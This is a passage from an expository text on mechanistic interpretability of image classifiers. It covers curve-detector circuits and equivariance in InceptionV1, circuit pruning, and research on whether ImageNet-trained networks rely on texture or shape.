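The arcs of positive weights turn with the preferred orientation of the curve detector. Olah and colleagues describe this as equivariance, a term from the mathematics of symmetry. A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x).$$

Here $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ lists the activations of the ten curve units at one point, and $g$ is a rotation about that point. Rotating the image moves each activation to the next unit in the family, as Cammarata and colleagues saw when they rotated photographs.

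We can work out what this requires of the weights. Suppose the image turns by an angle $\alpha$. A short curve that excited early unit $\phi$ at offset $\delta$ now excites early unit $\phi+\alpha$ at the rotated offset $R_\alpha\delta$. For curve unit $\theta+\alpha$ to respond to the new image as unit $\theta$ did to the old one, it is enough for each piece to keep its weight:

$$W_{\phi+\alpha\,\to\,\theta+\alpha}(R_\alpha\delta)=W_{\phi\to\theta}(\delta).$$

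The weights therefore depend only on the angle between the two units, and the picture they form rotates.

Convolution gives a unit the same weights at every position, but nothing in the architecture requires two units to be rotated copies of each other. Training presumably produces these copies because photographs contain curves in many orientations and the same solution works for all of them.

The symmetry is only approximate. A square grid of 25 weights maps exactly onto itself only under quarter turns, and the family of ten has gaps. Olah and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, which they acknowledge choosing for their clean weights and even spacing. They also warn that one member of a family may have slightly different connections, which someone who studied only its neighbours would miss.

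The researchers tested their understanding by training a network roughly inspired by InceptionV1, in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way at any rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 reflect the structure of the task, similar ones should appear in the new network. It learned curve, boundary and oriented fur detectors, along with "divot" detectors for sharp curves that stick out. The informative result is which features appeared, since the design guaranteed that some features would have rotated copies. The researchers did not try to tune the network, and its accuracy was very poor, so the experiment shows little about whether these features make a good classifier.

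### A curve detector written by hand

If the researchers understood the algorithm, they should have been able to write it themselves. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, building up to curve detectors. It was what software engineers call a "clean-room" reimplementation, because it set the weights from the researchers' account of the circuit, without training or copying the learned values. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but its repeated, rotated patterns make a short program possible.

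*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-written curve detectors with the natural ones by showing both the same drawn curves. The hand-written detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

This match is good evidence that edges, lines and early curves, combined along tangents, are sufficient to produce the tuning of the natural units, because the hand-written units would probably have failed if the explanation had left out an essential step. Different weights can produce similar responses, so the match alone doesn't prove that the natural network works the same way. But the researchers had also found the tangent pattern in the natural weights, which together with the match makes a strong case that it does.

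The reconstruction reproduces the geometry of curve detection but leaves out much of what makes the natural units work in photographs. Drawn curves lack the varied colours and surfaces of a real scene, and the hand-written network, unlike the original, wasn't robust to colour and texture. While tracing the early layers, Cammarata found that the shape units take in increasingly sophisticated texture and colour units.

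### What else the early layers contain

Curve detectors are a small part of early vision. The first five layers contain 1,056 units, which the OpenAI researchers sorted by hand into families. The table lists some of the main families.

| Layer | Units | Edges and shapes | Texture, colour and brightness |
|---|---:|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters | colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | complex Gabors | colour contrast, low-frequency patterns |
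| conv2d2 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, diverging lines | colour contrast, hatching and other textures |
| 3a | 256 | early curves, small circles, eyes, triangles | high-low frequency, black and white, fur precursors |
| 3b | 480 | curves, circles, spirals, boundaries, small heads | oriented fur, a colour surrounded by another colour |

*Distill*, a summary of the taxonomy in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, reports that 85% of the units in conv2d0 detect lines or contrasting colours. Such simple labels cover a smaller share of the units in later layers. A later issue of the newsletter reports 30 curve-related units in 3b, about 6% of the layer. All of them are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which are the widest in the layer and so have the most room to fit an arc.

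The researchers call the families ad hoc. They studied some units in great detail and gave many others only a few minutes. Many units in 3b respond partly to an animal body part and partly to other things, and fit no simple description. The researchers also couldn't categorise unit 44 of the early layer conv2d1, which Gorton's sparse autoencoder later split into brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabors.

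The division into two columns is also less strict than it looks. Colour-contrast units help to detect lines, and texture units help to detect object boundaries, so a unit's preferred stimulus doesn't always show what later units use that unit for.

### Does the arrangement of the parts matter?

A detector for a complex object could work in a crude way, by responding to the right parts in any arrangement. The weights would reveal this. Suppose a unit gives part $c$ the same weight $v_c$ at every offset. Its input is then

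$$b+\sum_c v_c\sum_\delta a_c(p+\delta),$$

which depends only on the total amount of each part within the filter's window. Moving the parts around inside the window changes nothing, provided they stay recognisable to the earlier units. If the weights differ between offsets, moving the parts does change the input. Even then, the input is a sum, so a strong response to one part can compensate for the absence of another.

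The black-and-white detector in 3a fires when none of several colours is present, because nearly all its large weights are negative and come from colour units. It doesn't depend on how shapes are arranged, but the circle detectors do. Small circle and eye detectors in 3a combine a primitive circle detector from conv2d2 with early curves placed so that they bend around a common centre. Larger circle detectors in 4a combine the curve detectors of 3b in much the same way. The network also has units called evolutes, which respond to curves facing away from the middle. Circle and evolute detectors use the same kinds of curves in different places, so neither would respond to those curves in a jumbled arrangement.

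Triangle detectors in 3a combine lines from conv2d2, which must be in suitable places, some of them shifted to one side of the unit's centre. The name may suggest too specific a purpose, because later units often seem to use these detectors just to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to detect convex boundaries.

Boundary detectors in 3b look at first like edge or curve detectors, but they also respond to changes in colour and in the fineness of the pattern. Perhaps the most important cue comes from units in 3a that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth or blurred one on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* counts fifteen of these units, a family the researchers had not expected to find. A group of high-frequency units in conv2d2 excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and a group of low-frequency units does the reverse.

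A transition between fine and coarse patterns often marks the edge of an object in a photograph, since the background may be out of focus. The boundary detector responds to this transition largely regardless of which side has the fine pattern. The boundary must have the right orientation, though, so scattering patches of both patterns would remove much of the signal. Because the network uses a difference in texture to detect part of a shape, it is hard to sort early units into shape units and texture units. A network that lost its texture units would probably lose some of its ability to detect contours too.

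Some fur detectors in 3b also blur the distinction between texture and shape, because they respond to a texture but require it to be arranged in a certain way. They detect fur that parts in a particular direction, like the hair on a head, by combining fur units from 3a so that the strands converge. A uniform patch of fur pointing one way would supply only some of the right input. The arrangement covers only a small patch, and it can occur on a dog's head or on a separate piece of fur.

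### Dog heads seen from two sides

Around a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 develops many units that detect dogs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace one group of these units through four layers. Over three layers, the network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each inhibits the other. Later units respond to both orientations.

An idealised version makes the logic clear. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence and a later unit adds the results, the later unit receives

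$$\max(0,l-r)+\max(0,r-l)=|l-r|.$$

This has the same form as the sum for the complex Gabors, which respond to an edge whichever side is dark. The unit responds to a head facing either direction, but does not respond if the evidence for both directions is equally strong at the same place. The researchers compare this to XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The learned weights only approximate this pattern.

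The weights also depend on position. Units that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. Where the two pathways join, the region in which a head excites the later unit extends from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, so the snouts can converge on the same point. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, as "a jumble of them together". They were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more sophisticated solution.

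However, they add in a note that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors more directly, bypassing the left and right units. A scrambled dog head might therefore fail to excite either oriented pathway but still excite the final unit through its eyes, snout and fur. To find out, we would have to compare the strength of the two routes or show the unit scrambled heads. The oriented pathways are good evidence that the network detects arrangements of parts, but the final head detector may not require the parts to be in the right arrangement.

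Left and right versions of the same unit become common in the middle layers, where rotated versions are less prominent. For instance, some units respond to a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite these units on one side and inhibit them on the other, while other units, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite. A mirrored set responds when the person and animal swap places. A jumble of human and dog parts on each side would both excite and inhibit these units, so they depend on the layout, at least in terms of which creature is on which side.

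### A car detector and its disappearance

A unit in layer 4c responds to cars. Window detectors excite it through the upper part of its filter, and wheel detectors through the lower part. Its weights therefore encode a layout, and an upside-down car or a pile of wheels and windows should excite it less. Positions in this layer are 16 pixels apart, so even a 5×5 filter can only compare inputs whose centres are up to 64 pixels apart in each direction. Each input covers a wide region, so the unit can respond to much of a car, but its weights specify only a coarse arrangement of windows above wheels rather than an exact outline.

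The next layer has no equally clear car detector. Olah and colleagues found that the car unit's connections spread its signal over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. They call it superposition when a network stores a feature as a pattern across units that also serve other features. This saves units and causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

A layer can represent more features than it has units because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A layer with $n$ units has at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If each feature has its own such direction, a later unit can pick out one feature with only slight interference from the rest, provided few are active at once.

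The car circuit is much harder to follow after layer 4c because superposition produces polysemantic units. The car's layout might survive in the units' combined activations, but inspecting the units one at a time would not show whether it does.

### Can a program find the same circuits?

People chose which connections to examine in all these circuits. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) point out that examining only the car detector's connections from window, wheel and car-body detectors leaves out all its other inputs. Researchers then need a way to tell how much of the unit's behaviour the chosen connections reproduce.

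Their method removes connections from the trained network and checks whether a target unit still responds as before. It works on kernels, each of which is the grid of weights from one earlier unit to one later unit. If $f(\theta;x)$ is the target's response to image $x$ with the original weights $\theta$, the aim is to find a reduced set $\bar\theta$ that solves

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\sum_i\big|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\big|,\qquad \|\bar\theta\|_0\le\kappa,\quad \bar\theta_j\in\{\theta_j,0\}.$$

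At most $\kappa$ weights may remain, each with its original value. Retraining is not allowed because it could create a circuit that wasn't in the original network.

Trying every possible set would take too long, so the researchers gave each kernel a score. Their preferred score averages $|a\,\partial f/\partial a|$ over the positions of the kernel's output, where $a$ is the output at one position. This product estimates how much the target $f$ would change if $a$ were zero. They added the scores over 2,000 photographs and kept the highest-scoring kernels. In AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18 and Inception, this preserved the responses of sampled units better than keeping the largest weights.

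The feature visualisation of one unit in AlexNet's third layer was also misleading, because it suggested a complicated function. The unit depended on 12,864 kernels, but Hamblin and colleagues reduced its circuit to 13 kernels whose output still correlated highly with the original. The circuit seemed mainly to check for a magenta dot to the right of centre. Few units are that simple. When the researchers kept only 0.1% of the kernels in a copy of AlexNet that they had trained further to have fewer strong connections, no path remained from the image to the target in about 81% of cases.

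Their closest parallel to the curve work was a study of a unit in AlexNet's fourth layer that detects concentric circles. They showed it quarter-circle arcs of various sizes and orientations, then extracted the circuit responsible for its response to one arc. This circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes in the same orientation, but not to arcs in other orientations. A circuit for a differently oriented arc shared less than 10% of its kernels with the first. The circle detector therefore adds the outputs of largely separate arc circuits, much as the circle detectors in InceptionV1 combine curve detectors in different orientations. Drawn corners inhibited the unit, also through separate circuits for different orientations, and this inhibition helps it distinguish circles from squares.

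In the modified AlexNet, the method also separated the two meanings of a polysemantic unit that responded to both terrier faces and ridged metal cylinders. As the researchers pruned the terrier circuit, it lost most of its response to cylinders, and the cylinder circuit likewise lost most of its response to terriers. The two circuits shared their first-layer computations but diverged in later layers. When the researchers divided the same images at random instead of by category, the resulting circuits were nearly identical. The unit was therefore combining two different computations, not detecting a property that terriers and cylinders share. This fits the account of superposition in InceptionV1, although the car example concerns one feature spread over many units rather than two features in one unit.

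These results support the general picture but don't independently confirm the particular circuits in InceptionV1. Hamblin and colleagues included Inception in their overall scores, but their worked examples all came from AlexNet, and they did not re-derive the curve circuit of 3b, the paired dog-head pathways or the car detector. A high correlation over ordinary photographs also doesn't rule out differences on unusual images, because a connection that rarely matters in photographs may matter a great deal in a picture that combines one animal's outline with another's skin.

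More recent work extracts circuits for whole classes rather than inner units. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 class outputs. The median circuit needed only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score on their measure of accuracy. Moderate pruning often raised the score above the original, with a median peak of 188% of the original score when about 13% of the connections remained. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between pathways. If so, pruning for one class removes some of the competition that shapes the network's actual answer. The scores measure how few connections can support a class, but not whether those connections carry its shape or its texture.

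## How strongly do networks of this design decide by texture?

To test whether shape or texture decides a network's answer, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of an object from one category with the texture of an object from another. They showed the pictures to four networks and a group of people. GoogLeNet chose the texture's category more than twice as often as the shape's, while people almost always chose the shape's.

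### How the experiment worked

The pictures came from 16 categories: five animals (cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants), five vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and airplanes) and six everyday objects (chairs, clocks, bottles, knives, ovens and keyboards). People chose directly among these categories. The networks classified the pictures into ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, and the researchers mapped the results to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that sorts word meanings into a hierarchy. For example, "tabby cat" became "cat".

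The shapes came from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category. The textures came from 48 photographs, three per category. The researchers replaced any photograph that any of the four networks misclassified, because if a network can't recognise elephant skin on its own, its failure to classify a cat in elephant skin as an elephant doesn't show which cue it favours.

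This precaution works better for texture than for shape. The texture photographs contain little besides texture, so a network that classifies them correctly must be able to use texture. The object photographs contain both texture and shape, so a network could classify them correctly without recognising the shape.

To combine the photographs, the researchers used style transfer, a method that Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. It relies on the activations of a separate trained network. In the notation of the first section, the texture of a picture is summarised by its Gram matrix,

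$$G_{kl}=\sum_{x,y}a_k(x,y)\,a_l(x,y),$$

which records how strongly units $k$ and $l$ respond in the same places. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix doesn't record where those places are. To put elephant skin on a cat, the method adjusts the pixels of an image to reduce

$$\alpha\sum_{k,x,y}\big(a_k(x,y)-a_k^{\text{cat}}(x,y)\big)^2+\beta\sum_{k,l}\big(G_{kl}-G_{kl}^{\text{skin}}\big)^2 .$$

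The first term keeps the activations of the cat photograph in their places. The second, which the full method applies at several layers, reproduces the texture statistics of the skin. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two.

The researchers made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excludes the 80 pictures in which the two categories were the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. This leaves 1,200 pictures in which shape and texture conflict.

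Ten people took part in the main conflict experiment. In each trial they saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The noise was meant to limit feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system, because the networks have no such feedback. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. People were asked to click on the category they saw and were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

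### Silhouettes and edge drawings

The researchers first tested the networks and people on pictures in which shape and texture didn't conflict. Both recognised almost all of the original photographs and did equally well on greyscale versions, so the networks didn't need colour to recognise these objects.

The next pictures removed the texture. One set showed each object as a solid black silhouette on white. For another, a standard edge-finding program reduced each photograph to thin outlines. The networks recognised far fewer silhouettes than people did, and the gap was even larger for the outlines.

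These results suggest that the networks depend on texture, but the networks may instead have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The networks had trained on photographs, which look very different from black shapes and line drawings. Networks often fail on unfamiliar kinds of image, whichever cue they normally use. Geirhos and colleagues point this out, and for this reason they moved on to style transfer, which produces images with more natural statistics.

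In *Curve Detectors*, drawn curves excited the curve units in layer 3b more strongly than almost anything in ImageNet. If these units respond similarly to the outlines of whole objects, the networks' trouble with edge drawings probably arises in later layers. This is only a guess, because neither study measured the curve units' responses to the edge drawings.

### The shape bias

An answer to a conflict picture can match its shape, its texture or neither. Let $n_s$ be the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The shape bias is

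$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

If a network's answers to the 1,200 conflict pictures matched the shape 234 times, the texture 516 times and neither 450 times, its shape bias would be $234/750=31.2\%$, which is GoogLeNet's actual score. But its answers would match the shape in only $234/1200=19.5\%$ of all trials, and the texture in 43%. These counts are invented, and other counts would give the same score.

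The table shows the measured biases. The last column lists the networks in which Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors.

| Tested on conflict pictures | Shape bias | Texture answers per shape answer | Closest network with reported curve detectors |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 0.04 | |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 1.3 | AlexNet |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 2.2 | InceptionV1 (same design) |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 3.5 | ResNetV2-50 |
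| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 4.8 | VGG19 |

Random guessing would match the shape and the texture equally often, giving a shape bias of 50%. All four networks fall below that. Their bias toward texture is mild in AlexNet, intermediate in GoogLeNet and strong in VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues also found a texture bias in a very deep network (ResNet-152), a very wide one (DenseNet-121) and a very compact one (SqueezeNet).

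The formula leaves out answers that match neither category, and these are common. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both networks and people. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that, with answers restricted to the benchmark's own categories, a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks matched the shape an average of 20% of the time and the texture 30%. About half of the networks' answers therefore matched neither.

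These averages also show that shape has some influence. Every pairing of shape and texture has the same number of pictures, so if a network's answers didn't depend on shape, they would match the shape of a conflict picture at most one time in 15, or about 7%. The networks matched the shape far more often. A texture bias is therefore a matter of degree, and even GoogLeNet gives nearly one shape answer for every two texture answers.

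Two control experiments changed the instructions given to people. When the researchers told people to ignore the texture, they responded almost as they did under neutral instructions. When told to ignore the shape, they still showed a substantial shape bias. So the high human score doesn't seem to come from people guessing what the experimenters wanted.

In a third control, Geirhos and colleagues cut out pieces of texture along an object's silhouette instead of using style transfer. People again favoured shape, while the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. The researchers find this version harder to interpret because its pictures don't separate shape and texture as clearly. Still, the result suggests that the exact percentages depend on how the pictures are made, and that GoogLeNet's 31.2% wouldn't hold for every conflict between shape and texture.

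### Texture bias in networks with curve detectors

Researchers have reported curve detectors and measured a preference for texture in both AlexNet and GoogLeNet. For the other two designs, they reported curve detectors in VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 but measured the preference for texture in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. VGG19 has three more layers with weights than VGG-16, and ResNetV2-50 changes the order of operations inside the blocks of ResNet-50. Because the designs are so similar, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 probably have curve detectors too, but the reports don't name these exact versions.

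Curve detectors evidently don't prevent a network from favouring texture. We can't tell from the four networks in the table whether they affect the shape bias at all, because all four, or their close relatives, have curve detectors. To find out, we would need to compare networks with and without curve detectors, or remove the detectors from one network and repeat the test.

Geirhos and colleagues also may not have tested the same trained copy of GoogLeNet that the OpenAI researchers studied. Nothing links the OpenAI work to the tested weights, and several trained copies of the design are in circulation, so it is safer to assume that the two differ. OpenVINO, a software kit for running trained networks, lists a Caffe version whose top prediction is correct for 68.9% of ImageNet pictures and a version from Google's TensorFlow software that scores 69.8%. The TensorFlow version may not be the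 copy that the OpenAI researchers studied.

Networks with similar accuracy may still differ in shape bias, because shape and texture usually indicate the same class in ordinary photographs. The 31.2% was measured on one copy of GoogLeNet, so it is only an estimate for the others. The dissected copy probably also favours texture, since every ordinary ImageNet network in the study did, but the estimate isn't good enough to predict its exact score. Testing that copy directly would be easy, because Geirhos and colleagues released their pictures and code.

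### How much can a network do with small patches?

A preference for texture would make sense if texture were enough to solve the task. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested a closely related idea in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* by building networks that can't use the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

They modified ResNet-50 by replacing many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that each unit in the last layer receives input from only a small square of the image. They called the result a BagNet, after older "bag of features" methods that count local features and ignore where they occur. A BagNet computes the evidence $e_m(p)$ for each class $m$ in each patch $p$, and the score of the class is the average over all $N$ patches:

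$$s_m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}e_m(p).$$

Shuffling the patches does not change this sum. GoogLeNet also ends by averaging over positions and applying a linear classifier. But its last units before this average can respond to the layout of a whole object, while a BagNet's can respond only to what fits inside one patch.

BagNets with patches 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the image's area, had the correct class among their top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues later reported 70.0% for 9-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The receptive field of a curve detector in 3b is up to 91 pixels wide, so a network can classify most of ImageNet without any unit that covers as much of a contour as a curve detector does.

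BagNets show that global shape is mostly unnecessary for ImageNet, but not that texture in the strict sense is enough, because small patches also contain local shapes. Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that gave the most evidence for each class. Flamingos were recognisable by their beaks, and book jackets by the text on the cover. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence was often fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. A beak or a finger has a shape of its own, so some of the local information that BagNets use is local shape.

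They also don't show that ordinary networks work this way, only that they could. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with several standard networks. In one test they covered parts of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. For parts that lie far enough apart, a BagNet must satisfy

$$s_m(I)-s_m\Big(I+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(s_m(I)-s_m(I+\delta_i)\big),$$

where $I$ is the picture and $\delta_i$ is the change that covers part $i$. In other words, the loss from covering all the parts equals the sum of the separate losses. A network that depends on how the parts fit together should break this rule, since an eye may count for more when there is a snout below it. VGG-16 came close to following the rule for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated from it more.

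In another test, Brendel and Bethge used Gram matrices to scramble the pictures into textures, which destroys the overall shape but keeps much of the local detail. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. This is strong evidence that VGG-16 can do without global shape, but it may be weak evidence about other designs. Brendel and Bethge mention that this scrambling method doesn't work for ResNet and DenseNet, for reasons that weren't well understood. VGG-16 also has the lowest shape bias of the four networks in the table, so GoogLeNet may depend less on local features than VGG-16.

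### Can different training change the bias?

If networks favour texture because texture is enough to classify the training pictures, then removing useful texture from those pictures should make them favour shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Because the styles are random, local texture no longer indicates the class, but the large contours mostly survive.

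To check that classifying the new pictures required more than local features, they trained BagNets on them as well. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the correct class was among the five best guesses.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
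|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

Limiting the network to 9-pixel patches lowers its accuracy by 23 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by 69 on stylised pictures. Small patches therefore lose most of their usefulness when the texture is misleading, and a network has to combine information over larger regions. The ordinary ResNet-50 did poorly on the stylised pictures, which suggests that it had relied on details that the stylisation replaced.

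Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. The researchers made the training and test pictures with different style-transfer methods, so the network couldn't simply have learned to ignore the marks of one method. The shape bias of AlexNet and VGG-16 also rose. Since the same architecture can classify mainly by texture or mainly by shape, Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the design of the networks.

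That conclusion is mostly right, but the choice of dataset isn't the only factor. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were all trained on ImageNet, yet their shape biases range from 17% to 43%. The bias also isn't limited to ImageNet, because a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, had a similar one. Texture may be enough for a network to classify ordinary photographs in general.

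The experiment also doesn't include GoogLeNet, because the researchers retrained their networks with a software library that didn't offer it at the time. GoogLeNet would probably respond to stylised pictures the same way as the other three, but we have no measurement of how much its bias would change.

The researchers started this experiment with networks already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results than training from scratch. The jump from 22% to 81% therefore shows how far further training can shift an existing network. This training may have built new shape features or given more weight to existing ones, and a test of the final answers can't distinguish between the two.

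Shape-biased training had some practical benefits. A network trained on both sets of pictures and then again on ImageNet classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly on the first guess, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. It also worked better as the basis for a system that locates objects in pictures. But shape bias alone doesn't account for the benefits. On a standard test with 15 kinds of image corruption, the network trained only on stylised pictures had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. Training on both sets lowered the score to 69.3. A wider variety of training pictures may explain part of that improvement.

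A high shape bias also doesn't guarantee that a network has learned to recognise global shape. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested networks on scenes whose elements together form the outline of a familiar object. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures named the hidden shape in 14.3% of cases, while an ordinary ResNet-50 did so in 8.7%. The improvement is small compared with the large rise in shape bias that such training produces on the conflict pictures.

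### Shape bias in later models

The results described so far come from networks of 2012 to 2018, but ordinary training still tends to produce a texture bias. Lu and colleagues put the typical shape bias of neural networks at 20% to 40%. Kim and colleagues measured about 23% for a standard ResNet-50, nearly the same as in the original study, although they dispute that the conflict pictures measure the bias reliably. They found no clear preference for shape on those pictures across several OpenCLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to produce images, lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a different set of conflict pictures and found that standard image encoders still favoured texture,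 but that training with the help of language moved them towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the bias of models that combine vision and language depends partly on the language component, and that the wording of the prompt can shift it.

The highest shape bias scores come from a change in training rather than a larger model. Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that started out blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and gradually became clearer, to imitate how human sight develops from birth. Its shape bias reached 90%, compared with 34% with normal training, and was higher than that of every other model they tested, including large vision-language models. A milder version of the training gave a shape bias of 70% and slightly better accuracy than normal training (65.0% against 63.0%). When Lu and colleagues tried the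 three changes separately, contrast had the largest effect. Gradually increasing only the contrast gave a shape bias of 73%, whereas gradually increasing only the sharpness gave 41%.

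## Does the cue-conflict test measure reliance on texture?

GoogLeNet's shape bias of 31.2% was measured on pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. Critics of the test mostly accept that ImageNet-trained networks favour the texture in these pictures, but they dispute whether this shows how the networks recognise ordinary photographs. Some of their objections affect only the size of the score, while others affect what "texture" can mean. The least damaging objections concern the score's formula.

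### What the ratio leaves out

The shape bias doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue, as the invented counts in the previous section showed. Kim and colleagues point out that a higher score can therefore mean that a network has become worse at recognising textures rather than better at recognising shapes. When they reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2, the networks made more mistakes on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias rose.

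This is a good reason not to use the score alone to measure progress. It doesn't explain away the networks' preference for texture, which also appears in the raw counts.

Kim and colleagues also object to restricting a network's answers to the test's own categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" isn't a permitted answer, the network gets credit for recognising a cat. When the researchers allowed every label, however, convolutional networks matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict pictures on average and the texture in 21%. With restricted labels, the figures given earlier were 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Removing the restriction would therefore lower a shape bias calculated from the averages from 40% to 16%, making the preference for texture look stronger.

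### Do the pictures give shape a fair chance?

A more serious objection is that style transfer may damage the shape. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard in elephant skin whose shape is unrecognisable, and a bear that has disappeared under a clock texture. They also found that, across categories, networks' success at recognising shapes in the conflict pictures correlated with their success on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes. This suggests that style transfer preserves edges better than overall form.

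The best reply is that people chose the shape in 95.9% of their shape-or-texture answers, after seeing each picture for only a fifth of a second. The shapes must have remained recognizable to people in most of the pictures. People have more trouble with the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name the shape in some pictures and the texture in others. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may have preferred shape partly because the textures were hard to name.

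The damaged contours may still be harder for networks to use than for people. Texture also covers more of the picture than shape does, because style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat. Many of these networks average the activations of their last units over all positions, so a texture that fills the picture can contribute to the average from every position.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on conflict pictures that had texture only inside the object's silhouette. A corrected version of the shape bias rose consistently across 86 models. The increase was about as large as the one that training on stylised pictures produces in the ordinary test. Masking the background changed neither the networks nor the objects' outlines, so some of the measured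 texture bias must come from the background.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that presents the cues in purer form. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. If the correct category is in place $r_i$ in the network's ranking of all its answers to picture $i$, the network's sensitivity to a cue is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

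First place counts as 1, second place as a half, and so on. Texture made up 49% of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, whereas its texture preference on the cue-conflict pictures was 77%.

This shows that ResNet-50 can use shape fairly well when the shape is clear. But the researchers chose categories that people and networks could recognise from one cue, and aimed for similar accuracy on both cues, which partly explains a result near 50%. The new test is better for finding out which cues a network can use than which cue it follows when they conflict.

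### Preferring texture and needing it

Even a perfectly balanced conflict test would measure only which cue a network prefers, and a network can prefer texture without needing it. The toy network from the first section scores each animal as shape plus three times texture, so it follows texture in every conflict and classifies the cat in elephant skin as an elephant. If a filter removed all the fur from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the scores would be 1 for cat and 0 for elephant, and the network would still classify it as a cat.

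In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tried to measure reliance on each cue directly. They weakened one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and recorded how much the accuracy of people and networks fell.

To weaken global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To weaken local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

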